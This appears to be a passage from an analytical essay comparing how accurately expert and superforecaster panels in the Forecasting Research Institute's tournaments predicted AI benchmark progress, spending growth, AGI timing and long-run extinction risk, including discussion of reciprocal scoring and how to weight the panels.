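In the XPT, both panels forecast the same AI questions at the same time, and some of those questions have now closed. By mid-2025 FRI had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that presumably counts each deadline separately. The 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* notes that FRI promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, so participants had a reason to try hard on them.

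### The scores on 38 questions

Many of these questions asked for a quantity, such as a price or a test score, so the plain Brier score doesn't fit them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the participants' scores were spread. It found nearly identical scores for superforecasters and for experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time.

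Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile of the tournament. Some of that gap may be due to effort, because the participants had spent months on the project.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. That is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so using the median instead of an individual forecast mattered much more than which group the individual came from.

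Individual forecasters also did worse than two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The medians may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. On such questions it is hard to do better than expecting more of the same. The overall scores are therefore a poor measure of how well the panels foresaw AI progress, where change was fast.

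### Four surprises

FRI gives both panels' probabilities for four AI outcomes. Three are scores on standard language-model tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
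|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but they did not do well. If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time would score 0.25.

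Participants had some warning that forecasters could underestimate AI progress. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for forecasters to predict benchmark scores, and by the summer of 2022 the results on MATH and MMLU were well above their predictions. At least some XPT teams knew of such misses. In a summary of the teams' arguments that Hadshar wrote with FRI, one reason given for expecting advanced AI soon is that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

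Both panels also seem to have underestimated how fast AI companies would increase their spending. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Epoch's range for yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs was 34% to 91%. The superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%, and that of the experts, who in this comparison came from every field, was 6% to 20%. For algorithmic progress, the yearly improvement in what developers can get from the same computing power, Epoch's range was a factor of 1.6 to 4.5. The experts' range of 1.4 to 1.7 barely overlapped with it, and the superforecasters' range of 1.2 to 1.6 fell just short. Epoch's figures are estimates too, but the gap on spending growth is large enough to help explain why AI progress surprised both groups.

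### How much the four surprises should count

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probability for all of them together would be

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086,

or about one in 500. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives about one in 32,000. The outcomes would then be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts, a likelihood ratio of 65 to 1.

But if a single development, such as language models improving much faster than expected, would bring about all four outcomes, the chance of all four is roughly the chance of that development. The ratio for it is 2.5 if we use the panels' average probabilities, and 3.7 if we use their probabilities for the Olympiad, the least expected of the four. Counted as one surprise, the four outcomes therefore favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

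The right figure is probably somewhere between 3 and 65. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and a better general-purpose model tends to do better on all three. Like MATH, the Olympiad tests mathematical ability, so a forecaster who had seen the MATH result would have raised their Olympiad estimate. But a model can get much better at answering questions about a long story without being able to write an Olympiad proof. In 2024, a forecaster who knew only the QuALITY score would still have had good reason to doubt that a model would win gold within a year or so.

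If the four together carry as much information as two independent surprises, the ratio is the square root of 65, or about 8 to 1. Someone previously undecided about which panel better understood near-term AI progress would favour the experts with 89% confidence. That confidence would be 75% at 3 to 1 and over 98% at 65 to 1. An exact calculation would need each panel's probability of all four outcomes happening together, which can't be worked out from separate forecasts.

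This ratio only compares the panels with each other. Assuming independence, a person who had given each outcome 60% would have beaten the experts by 65 to 1, the same margin by which the experts beat the superforecasters. The ratio also uses only four questions, which FRI singled out in a passage about how far forecasters had underestimated AI, although the resolved set included other indicators of AI progress. Selecting cases where progress was surprisingly fast favours whichever panel expected faster progress, so a fair calculation would use every resolved AI question.

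### Knowledge of AI, or optimism about technology

The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it, or because specialists generally expect technology to advance quickly and AI happened to do so. The climate questions help distinguish between these explanations, because climate technology advanced more slowly than either panel expected.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
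|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The experts were more optimistic and less accurate than the superforecasters on both questions. They overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 60, while the superforecasters overestimated it by a factor of 32. The experts thus expected faster progress than the superforecasters on all six of these AI and climate questions. They were more accurate on the four where progress was fast and less accurate on the two where it was slow, which is the pattern that general optimism about technology would produce.

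It isn't strong evidence, though. The XPT had only nine climate specialists, and they were mostly or entirely different people from its 32 AI specialists. The climate specialists may have been too hopeful about their field while the AI specialists understood theirs. The overall scores don't settle this either, because experts and superforecasters tied. The experts' advantage on these four AI questions must have been small on FRI's scale, or they must have done worse than superforecasters on other questions.

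FRI could test this with data it already has. It assigned the shorter-run questions at random, so some AI specialists presumably forecast the price of hydrogen. If they were as optimistic about hydrogen as about the MATH benchmark, general optimism would explain much of their advantage. If they gave cautious forecasts outside their field, knowledge of AI would be the better explanation.

In a later test, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how the 421 respondents did. Progress beat some forecasts and fell short of others. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI. They were also unusually worried about AI's risks, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo human workers at everything would lead to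 an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
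| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

In this survey, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but they were no more accurate. Those who expected them later did slightly better, though the difference was well within chance.

The respondents forecast benchmark results much more accurately than the XPT's panels had. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and an average of 81% of those ranges did across the five benchmarks. But they were forecasting only about a year ahead, and they had more recent evidence. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median FrontierMath forecast was well below the eventual result before the announcement and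 somewhat above it afterwards.

They were less accurate about consequences. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the actual figure. The median respondent also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI did raise the rating. Forecasts of extinction are also about consequences, so accuracy on benchmarks may be a poor guide to accuracy on extinction.

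### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction

FRI also checked whether participants who did well on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk than those who did badly. It divided them into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' medians. It then calculated the correlation between each person's accuracy and their forecasts of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

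That fits the panels' results. They were about equally accurate, but one put the risk of extinction eight times as high as the other did, so accuracy can't be much use for predicting who is worried.

The more people the study included, the smaller the correlation its result can rule out. At the usual significance threshold, a study of *n* people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 2.8/√*n*. This assumes the accuracy scores measure skill perfectly, which they can't when each person answered only some of the 38 questions.

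Luck in the scores weakens any observed correlation. If a share *s* of the variation in people's scores comes from lasting skill, the observed correlation will be √*s* times the true one. The last column below assumes that skill and luck each account for half the variation. The counts of superforecasters and AI experts include only those who answered the question on AI catastrophe.

| Group | People | Detectable correlation, perfect scores | Detectable correlation, half luck |
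|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the tournament | 169 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| AI experts | 30 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, since people dropped out and many AI experts never saw a given AI question. Among the AI experts alone, FRI could easily have missed even a strong link between skill and worry. Across the whole tournament, it would probably have found a strong link but could well have missed a true correlation of 0.2.

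To see how much a correlation that small would matter, suppose beliefs about extinction are spread out as in the imaginary population described earlier, where one standard deviation is a factor of ten in the odds. With a correlation of 0.2, someone one standard deviation more skilled than average would be expected to give odds higher or lower by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. At 0.3 the factor would be 2. A link too weak for FRI to detect might therefore justify a modest adjustment to someone's forecast, but it would be a poor reason to choose one panel over another when their medians are eight times apart.

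The accuracy scores also covered topics from hydrogen to nuclear weapons. Skill at forecasting AI seems more relevant to predicting extinction from AI, but the tournament has too few resolved AI questions to measure each forecaster's skill.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

Few of the questions in FRI's LEAP surveys have resolved, but the early signs are that people are still underestimating progress on benchmarks.

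In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the level forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

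A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had solved three between them, with no model solving more than one. On such a small set, a score of five is consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast of the score was still wrong, but the jump in underlying ability may have been smaller than it appears.

In April and May 2026, FRI asked about a different measure, METR's estimate of the longest software task an AI model can complete with an 80% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's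 Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast, and the record would need to grow only about 10% to 13% more by the end of the year to exceed the other two.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports these forecasts, along with forecasts of when the figure would reach eight hours. Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, with a median of 2028 against 2030. Eight hours is fewer than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result, so the experts were allowing a long time for it.

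Across the LEAP surveys up to the end of 2025, experts and superforecasters had mostly given similar forecasts of progress, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more. On this question the superforecasters expected more, which is a reason not to assume that experts always will. The superforecasters' forecast also looks likely to be closer to the outcome.

The superforecasters have also revised their views more than the experts have. FRI twice asked both groups about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 means the most important technology of a decade and 8 means the most important of a century. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. This is some evidence that the superforecasters' habit of frequent updating carries over to AI.

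The trend rule has also succeeded on forecasting itself. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* extended the trend on ForecastBench. The best model then had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The paper projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

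De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that FRI announced in July 2026 that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on the test. The result came a few months earlier than the central projection and well inside the interval. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but a separate competition had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither result proves that people and machines forecast equally well, since a small difference could go undetected in both.

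### Nearly the same date for AGI

LEAP also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). FRI defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Participants estimated the chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did.

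Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the median arrival year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. People often quote such years without the condition, which makes AGI sound closer than the panels think. For the experts, multiplying the 80% chance of AGI before 2100 by the 50% chance that it would then arrive by 2050 gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but the panels' unconditional chance does not reach 50% until several years after the dates they gave.

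In the XPT, the superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. The definition and many of the participants were different, so nobody can say exactly how much opinion has moved. But disagreement about dates can no longer explain much of a gap in risk estimates between groups like these.

Suppose the XPT's superforecasters had accepted the new dates. In the survey after the tournament, their median chance of AI that could fully and cheaply replace human labour by 2070 was 13%. They put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% if such AI arrived by then, and at 0.225% overall. For these figures to be consistent, the risk without such AI must be about 0.11%:

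0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11% ≈ 0.225%.

The LEAP superforecasters' answers imply a chance of AGI by 2070 of perhaps 60%. Putting that in place of 13% gives

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 0.11% ≈ 0.64%.

The superforecasters' risk would nearly triple. The AI experts who answered the survey had a median of 2%, so the ratio between the panels would fall from about nine to three if the experts' figure stayed the same, but earlier AI would probably raise their estimate too. LEAP's definition also leaves out physical work, so 60% is probably too high for the kind of AI in the survey. The calculation is only a rough guide because it combines medians from different groups. It suggests that the superforecasters' errors about the speed of AI are a reason to raise their extinction forecast by a factor of two or three, but not to replace it with the experts' forecast.

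The remaining disagreements are about what such AI would do and, in part, how soon it would do it. Hadshar also gives the survey's forecasts for extinction by 2200, again supposing that such AI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 3% and the AI experts' was 7%, a ratio of little more than two. Under the same supposition, the ratio for extinction by 2100 was six. None of the benchmarks resolved so far tests either disagreement.

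### What comes due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose writing did much to draw attention to AI risk, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, so the outcome depends on what he decides to say. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1.

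The AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. If no such catastrophe happens, the likelihood ratio will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.003 to 1.

Other questions cover labour-force participation in rich countries, American spending on computer research, and the share of software and information services in the US economy. These may be the most useful for comparing the panels, because in 2022 the panels disagreed much more about AI's economic effects than about when it would arrive. New figures on hydrogen and carbon capture will show whether the experts' optimism about climate technology was wrong or only early.

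As more questions resolve, FRI can measure each person's accuracy better and test again whether accuracy is linked to long-run beliefs. If luck then accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores instead of half, the smallest correlation FRI could reliably detect across the whole tournament will fall from 0.30 to 0.25. It can't fall below 0.22 however many questions resolve, because the number of participants is fixed.

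## Looking for indirect signs of long-run accuracy

The XPT's short-run scores don't show whose long-run forecasts are better, so we have to rely on indirect signs, such as how well forecasters understand each other and whether their answers are consistent. People also argue from how each panel's members formed their views.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring pays people for intersubjective accuracy, or how well they predict what other forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two independent teams. The closer a forecaster's number is to the other team's median, the more they earn, so the organiser can ask, for example, about pandemic deaths over the next century and pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in.

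Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this should reward truth using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to pick it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, they should settle on the most accurate answer they can find.

Karger and colleagues use three imaginary forecasters to show how this can fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same number, they can win only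 by doing it too. That expectation is doubtful for AI risk, since the XPT's panels argued for four months and still disagreed.

The paper also has a mathematical model. Each forecaster does some research, which gives an unbiased estimate *x* of the true value *θ*. They then submit a forecast *f* and lose

*α*(*f* − *θ*)² + *π*(*f* − *f̄*)²,

plus the cost of their effort. Here *f̄* is everyone's average forecast, *α* is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and *π* is the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of what they expect the truth to be and what they expect the others to say. They have only *x* to go on, so both expectations equal *x*, and honesty pays best.

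This result depends on the forecasters having no information in common. Suppose they have all read the same book, and its estimate *y* is as reliable as the estimate *x* from each person's own research. An honest forecaster would report the midpoint of *x* and *y*. But everyone knows the book's estimate and nobody knows what the others' research found, so the prize gives every forecaster a reason to move closer to the book. If forecasters care equally about accuracy and the prize, their best strategy is to give *x* a weight of a third instead of a half. If they care nine times as much about the prize, the weight falls to one eleventh. Someone with an estimate of 1% from their own research and 10% from the book would then report about 9%, although they believe 5.5%.

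Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters might copy a bias they expect in others, or ignore information that only they have. They suggest addressing the second problem with large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams work for facts that anyone could look up, but they help less with a judgement that takes years of training, which an expert may not be able to pass on to teammates.

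### What the experiments tested

In June 2021 the same researchers asked people from an online panel to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, less than four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for accuracy prizes, and another for prizes for predicting what a panel of superforecasters would say. The third was told only that a lottery would decide the prizes. A few superforecasters also took part.

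| Group | People | Score for best guesses | Score for full ranges | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Prize for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Prize for predicting superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters, prize for accuracy | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The scores are medians, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better. The two prize groups did equally well on best guesses, and both beat the lottery group. On full ranges, which also included high and low values, the group predicting superforecasters did slightly worse than the group aiming for accuracy.

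This is good evidence that the method can replace ordinary scoring when the organiser knows of a reliable group to use as the target. But nobody knows which group is reliable on AI extinction. A forecaster would answer about 0.4% to match the XPT's superforecasters and about 3% to match its AI experts.

In a second experiment, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government immediately imposed various policies. This came closer to an unanswerable question, because nobody can observe the deaths under a policy that the government didn't adopt. The teams converged, but the method rewards agreement. It is more informative that, according to Karger and colleagues, the teams' policy recommendations still looked sound in hindsight.

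Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend such methods in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They argue that the methods would be worth using even if the gains were modest and extended only one to five years ahead.

### Better predictors were less worried

Participants in the XPT gave their own forecasts and, separately, predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. They therefore had little reason to move their own forecasts towards the crowd. FRI could then compare the beliefs of participants who predicted others' forecasts well with those of participants who predicted them badly.

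Clancy reports that among superforecasters, the fifth with the best intersubjective accuracy put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the same pattern for catastrophe and extinction from every source it asked about. Clancy thinks people who know what others will say probably understand the others' arguments best.

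Part of the pattern may come from measuring errors in percentage points. People often assume that others think as they do. The superforecasters' median was 1%, so a person at 0.1% who assumed that superforecasters agreed with them would be off by 0.9 percentage points. A person at 30% who made the same mistake would be off by 29 points, and their squared error would be about a thousand times larger. The two errors are much closer when measured as ratios, at factors of 10 and 30. Karger and colleagues found in the tournament that the strongest proponents of AI risk tended to overestimate other people's forecasts, which is what would happen if they assumed that others agreed with them.

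Predicting a group's judgments is also a different skill from predicting events in the world. A political reporter may know how every senator will vote on a bill without knowing what the bill will do to the economy. XPT participants could read what their teammates wrote, so a good score for predicting the group may partly reflect how closely they followed the discussion. There is some evidence that people who predict other forecasters well are also more accurate on short-range questions, but none for questions that resolve decades from now.

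Still, the finding deserves some weight. Participants in the XPT answered the two questions separately, so someone with a correct minority view could get a perfect score by knowing it was a minority view. The most worried participants often didn't know how unusual their views were, which suggests they hadn't taken in the other side's reasons. The finding counts mainly against forecasts like 7% and 32%. It is weaker evidence about the gap between the panels, because the best predictors in each still differed, by a factor of nearly three instead of six.

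FRI could test the inference by checking whether people who were good at predicting others did better on the 38 resolved questions.

### Answers that have to fit together

A coherence check tests whether a person's probabilities follow rules that hold whatever happens. For example, extinction can't be more likely than catastrophe, and extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100.

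Group medians are poorly suited to these checks because they needn't add up. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and natural causes total about 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. They could have given more than half the risk to other causes, or many of them could have rounded the total up to 1%, but the gap could also come from adding medians. Only each person's own answers can show whether anyone was inconsistent.

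Forecasts of exactly zero are a problem even when the probabilities add up, because someone who really gave an event no chance could never change their mind, whatever the evidence. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros across four sets of extinction forecasts. Some of them presumably meant "too small to bother with". Zeros were only 3% to 6% of the forecasts, so they hardly affect the medians.

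Converting a forecast into a yearly risk can also reveal an odd pattern. Clancy did this for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, after adjusting for the chance that AI or another disaster transforms the world first. The experts' forecasts imply a risk of 0.41% a year from 2030 to 2050 and 0.13% a year after that. For superforecasters, the yearly risk barely falls, from 0.06% to 0.05%. Clancy thinks forecasters may expect science to develop defences. Or the experts may have raised their probabilities too little for the fifty years after 2050. Their written reasons might show which explanation is right.

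These checks are better at exposing bad forecasts than at finding good ones, since consistent forecasters can still disagree widely.

### People who fear one disaster tend to fear the others

XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Some of this reflects a real connection, since advanced AI might help someone design a virus, but the pattern extends to asteroids and volcanoes. Clancy reports that the third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of a natural catastrophe by 2100 at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third.

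The worried participants' forecasts may reflect general pessimism. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested giving participants personality tests, and expected the worried ones to score higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety. That result would help explain the forecasts, but it wouldn't show whether anxious people overestimate these risks or calm people underestimate them.

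Another explanation is that a person's estimates for different hazards all depend on how fragile they think the world is. The death toll from a huge eruption, for example, depends on food stocks, trade and whether governments cooperate. Two people can agree on how often eruptions happen, but if one thinks each shock is ten times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity, that person's estimates will be ten times higher for every hazard. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient.

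FRI could separate the explanations by asking two questions about each hazard. For volcanoes, it could ask how likely an eruption of a given size is and how many people would die if it happened. General pessimism should raise both estimates, while a belief in fragility should raise only the second.

It isn't clear that the worried third was wrong about natural disasters. A 0.14% chance over 78 years is equivalent to one such disaster every 56,000 years, and a 0.01% chance to one every 780,000 years. The Toba volcano in Indonesia had an enormous eruption about 74,000 years ago, and researchers still dispute how many people it killed.

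Under either explanation, a person's high forecasts for AI, pandemics and nuclear war are not independent, because a mistake about how resilient societies are would make all three wrong.

### Clancy's case for the superforecasters

When Clancy chose between the panels for his 2023 report, he didn't feel qualified to judge the arguments about engineered pandemics himself. He preferred the superforecasters because forecasters who were good at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates, because the correlation between estimates for different hazards suggested that the experts were too pessimistic, and because the limited evidence on track records slightly favoured generalists.

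Clancy acknowledges that the correlation could instead mean that superforecasters are too optimistic, but he thinks this is less likely. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes may well study them and become experts, but he sees no reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes should enter forecasting tournaments and win. Tournaments also correct people who are too optimistic in general, while experts may never get such feedback.

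There are two problems with this. First, the correlation is between individuals, while the panels gave nearly the same median for extinction from natural causes. If general pessimism explained the gap between experts and superforecasters, their medians should have differed there too. Second, tournaments may reward people who underestimate rare disasters, because most of the coups and wars in tournament questions don't happen within a few months.

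Clancy cites two studies of track records. Rhys (2023) asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of development programmes after two to nine years. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but superforecasters gave better ranges. Ackerman (2014) reported experts' probabilities that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The low ends of their ranges add up to 1.23 expected attacks, the midpoints to 2.75 and the high ends to 5.4, whereas there was apparently one attack.

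The attack forecasts are weak evidence. If attacks happen independently and 2.75 is the right expected number, the chance of seeing one or none is still 24%. Exactly one attack is only about twice as likely under the low ends of the forecast ranges as under the midpoints. Ackerman's study also had no superforecasters to compare with the experts.

The 2025 accuracy results bear most directly on the argument from track records. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts tied overall, which removes most of the small advantage Clancy gave superforecasters.

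The results provide little evidence for or against his other two arguments. Suppose skill at predicting others has a correlation of 0.5 with real accuracy and −0.4 with risk estimates. If nothing else connects accuracy with risk estimates, the correlation between them will be only −0.2, which the tournament was too small to detect reliably. General pessimism about catastrophe is also hard to test with prices and benchmark scores. Clancy was writing about biology, so his argument needs separate support before anyone applies it to AI.

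### What experts may know

A forecaster without a theory of how AI might cause extinction has to start from a base rate, and for a new technology the base rate depends on what counts as a precedent. One traditional formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives an event a probability of

1 / (*n* + 2)

after *n* comparable cases in which it didn't happen. The XPT experts' 3% is what the rule gives after 31 harmless precedents, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is what it gives after 261. Someone who counts only the most transformative technologies might reach the first number, and someone who counts every major invention might reach the second.

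Knowing the mechanisms behind a risk could make long-run forecasts more accurate. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge has reason to expect a collapse, however long the bridge has stood. Similarly, AI experts may know how a system could acquire dangerous goals, or why its abilities might grow quickly. But the engineer can draw on having seen other cracked bridges fail, and nobody has seen an AI system more capable than humans at everything. The sceptical and concerned camps disagreed in 2023 partly about how far to trust a theory without such observations.

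Clancy points out that the superforecasters had heard the experts' arguments before giving their final forecasts. The experts had months to share any dangers the superforecasters hadn't thought of, so any remaining advantage would have to be something harder to put into words, such as a feel for how fast models improve.

Some of the experts may not have had deep knowledge of AI. A participant commenting on Astral Codex Ten thought that most of the AI-concerned camp had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with serious critics. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason to check each expert's field. Forecasting extinction also requires knowledge of how governments and societies respond to danger, which a machine-learning researcher may not have.

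### Whether the worry or the study came first

The usual objection to trusting AI risk experts is that people who already fear AI are more likely to enter the field. Their agreement would then reflect who joined more than how large the risk is. But studying the risk may itself make people worry, as one would expect if the arguments are good.

A one-time survey of the field can't show whether its members became worried by studying AI or were worried before they entered. Suppose 10% of people are worried about AI before they study it. If worried people are nine times as likely as others to enter the field, half of its members will be worried, even if studying AI changes nobody's mind. If worried people are no more likely to enter, but study convinces 44% of those who weren't worried, about half the field will again be worried. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking people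 for a forecast when they start and again several years later, including those who have left the field.

The research so far suggests that studying AI risk further has little effect on people who are already sceptical. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger said that participants in the 2023 collaboration had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. But FRI had chosen the sceptics because they still thought the risk was low after the XPT, so people without a settled view might react differently.

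A better experiment would randomly assign such people to spend several months studying either AI risk or an unrelated subject. The reading on AI risk would have to include strong work from both sides. If it came only from worried authors, a rise in worry might just show that those authors write persuasively.

### Karger's view on whom to trust

When Rodriguez asked which panel deserved more weight, Karger declined to choose. He said that the superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but that one may want to defer to the experts if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it.

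He also gave reasons why both panels could be wrong in the same direction. People may be unable to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a 1% risk, so the true risk could be lower than either median. But the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join the tournament. Karger was less concerned about this second possibility, because the XPT's experts gave estimates similar to those in earlier studies of experts.

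Three superforecasters told him that they weren't joining because they thought the experts were wrong and would rather do something else, such as crossword puzzles. If many others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general. Since the most worried experts were also absent, the XPT would then have understated the gap between the two groups.

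In 2024, Karger said he expected the first accuracy results to be "muddled", and called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right. The overall tie in 2025 fits his prediction. He also said that he had fairly strong beliefs about these risks and that the tournament hadn't changed them much.

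## Setting weights and combining the forecasts

Karger declined to choose between the panels, but anyone who acts on the forecasts gives each panel a weight, even if only implicitly. Using only the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast for extinction from AI gives the experts a weight of zero, and taking the midpoint of the two forecasts weights the panels equally. It's better to set the weights openly, before seeing the combined forecast. That means discounting each panel's track record for its distance from the question, splitting the question into parts, choosing a pooling rule, and checking whether the result would change a decision.

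### Discounting a track record

Suppose one panel has been more accurate than the other on short-run questions by *d* standard deviations, and let *r* be the correlation between short-run and long-run accuracy. If nobody knows anything else about the panels, the best guess at the long-run advantage is

*r* × *d*.

The expected advantage is smaller than the measured one because *r* is below 1. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The last column of the table assumes that each panel's accuracy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

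| Short-run advantage (*d*) | Correlation (*r*) | Expected long-run advantage | Chance that a random member of the better panel beats one of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 53% |
| 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 51% |

The widest gap FRI found between groups' short-run scores in the XPT was 0.18, and it wasn't statistically significant. Shrinkage reduces it to almost nothing, so these scores can't justify weights far from equal.

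Nobody knows *r* for horizons of decades. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters' accuracy in one year had a 0.65 correlation with their accuracy the next year on the same kind of question. The correlation is presumably lower for a question about 2100, but there are no data on how much lower.

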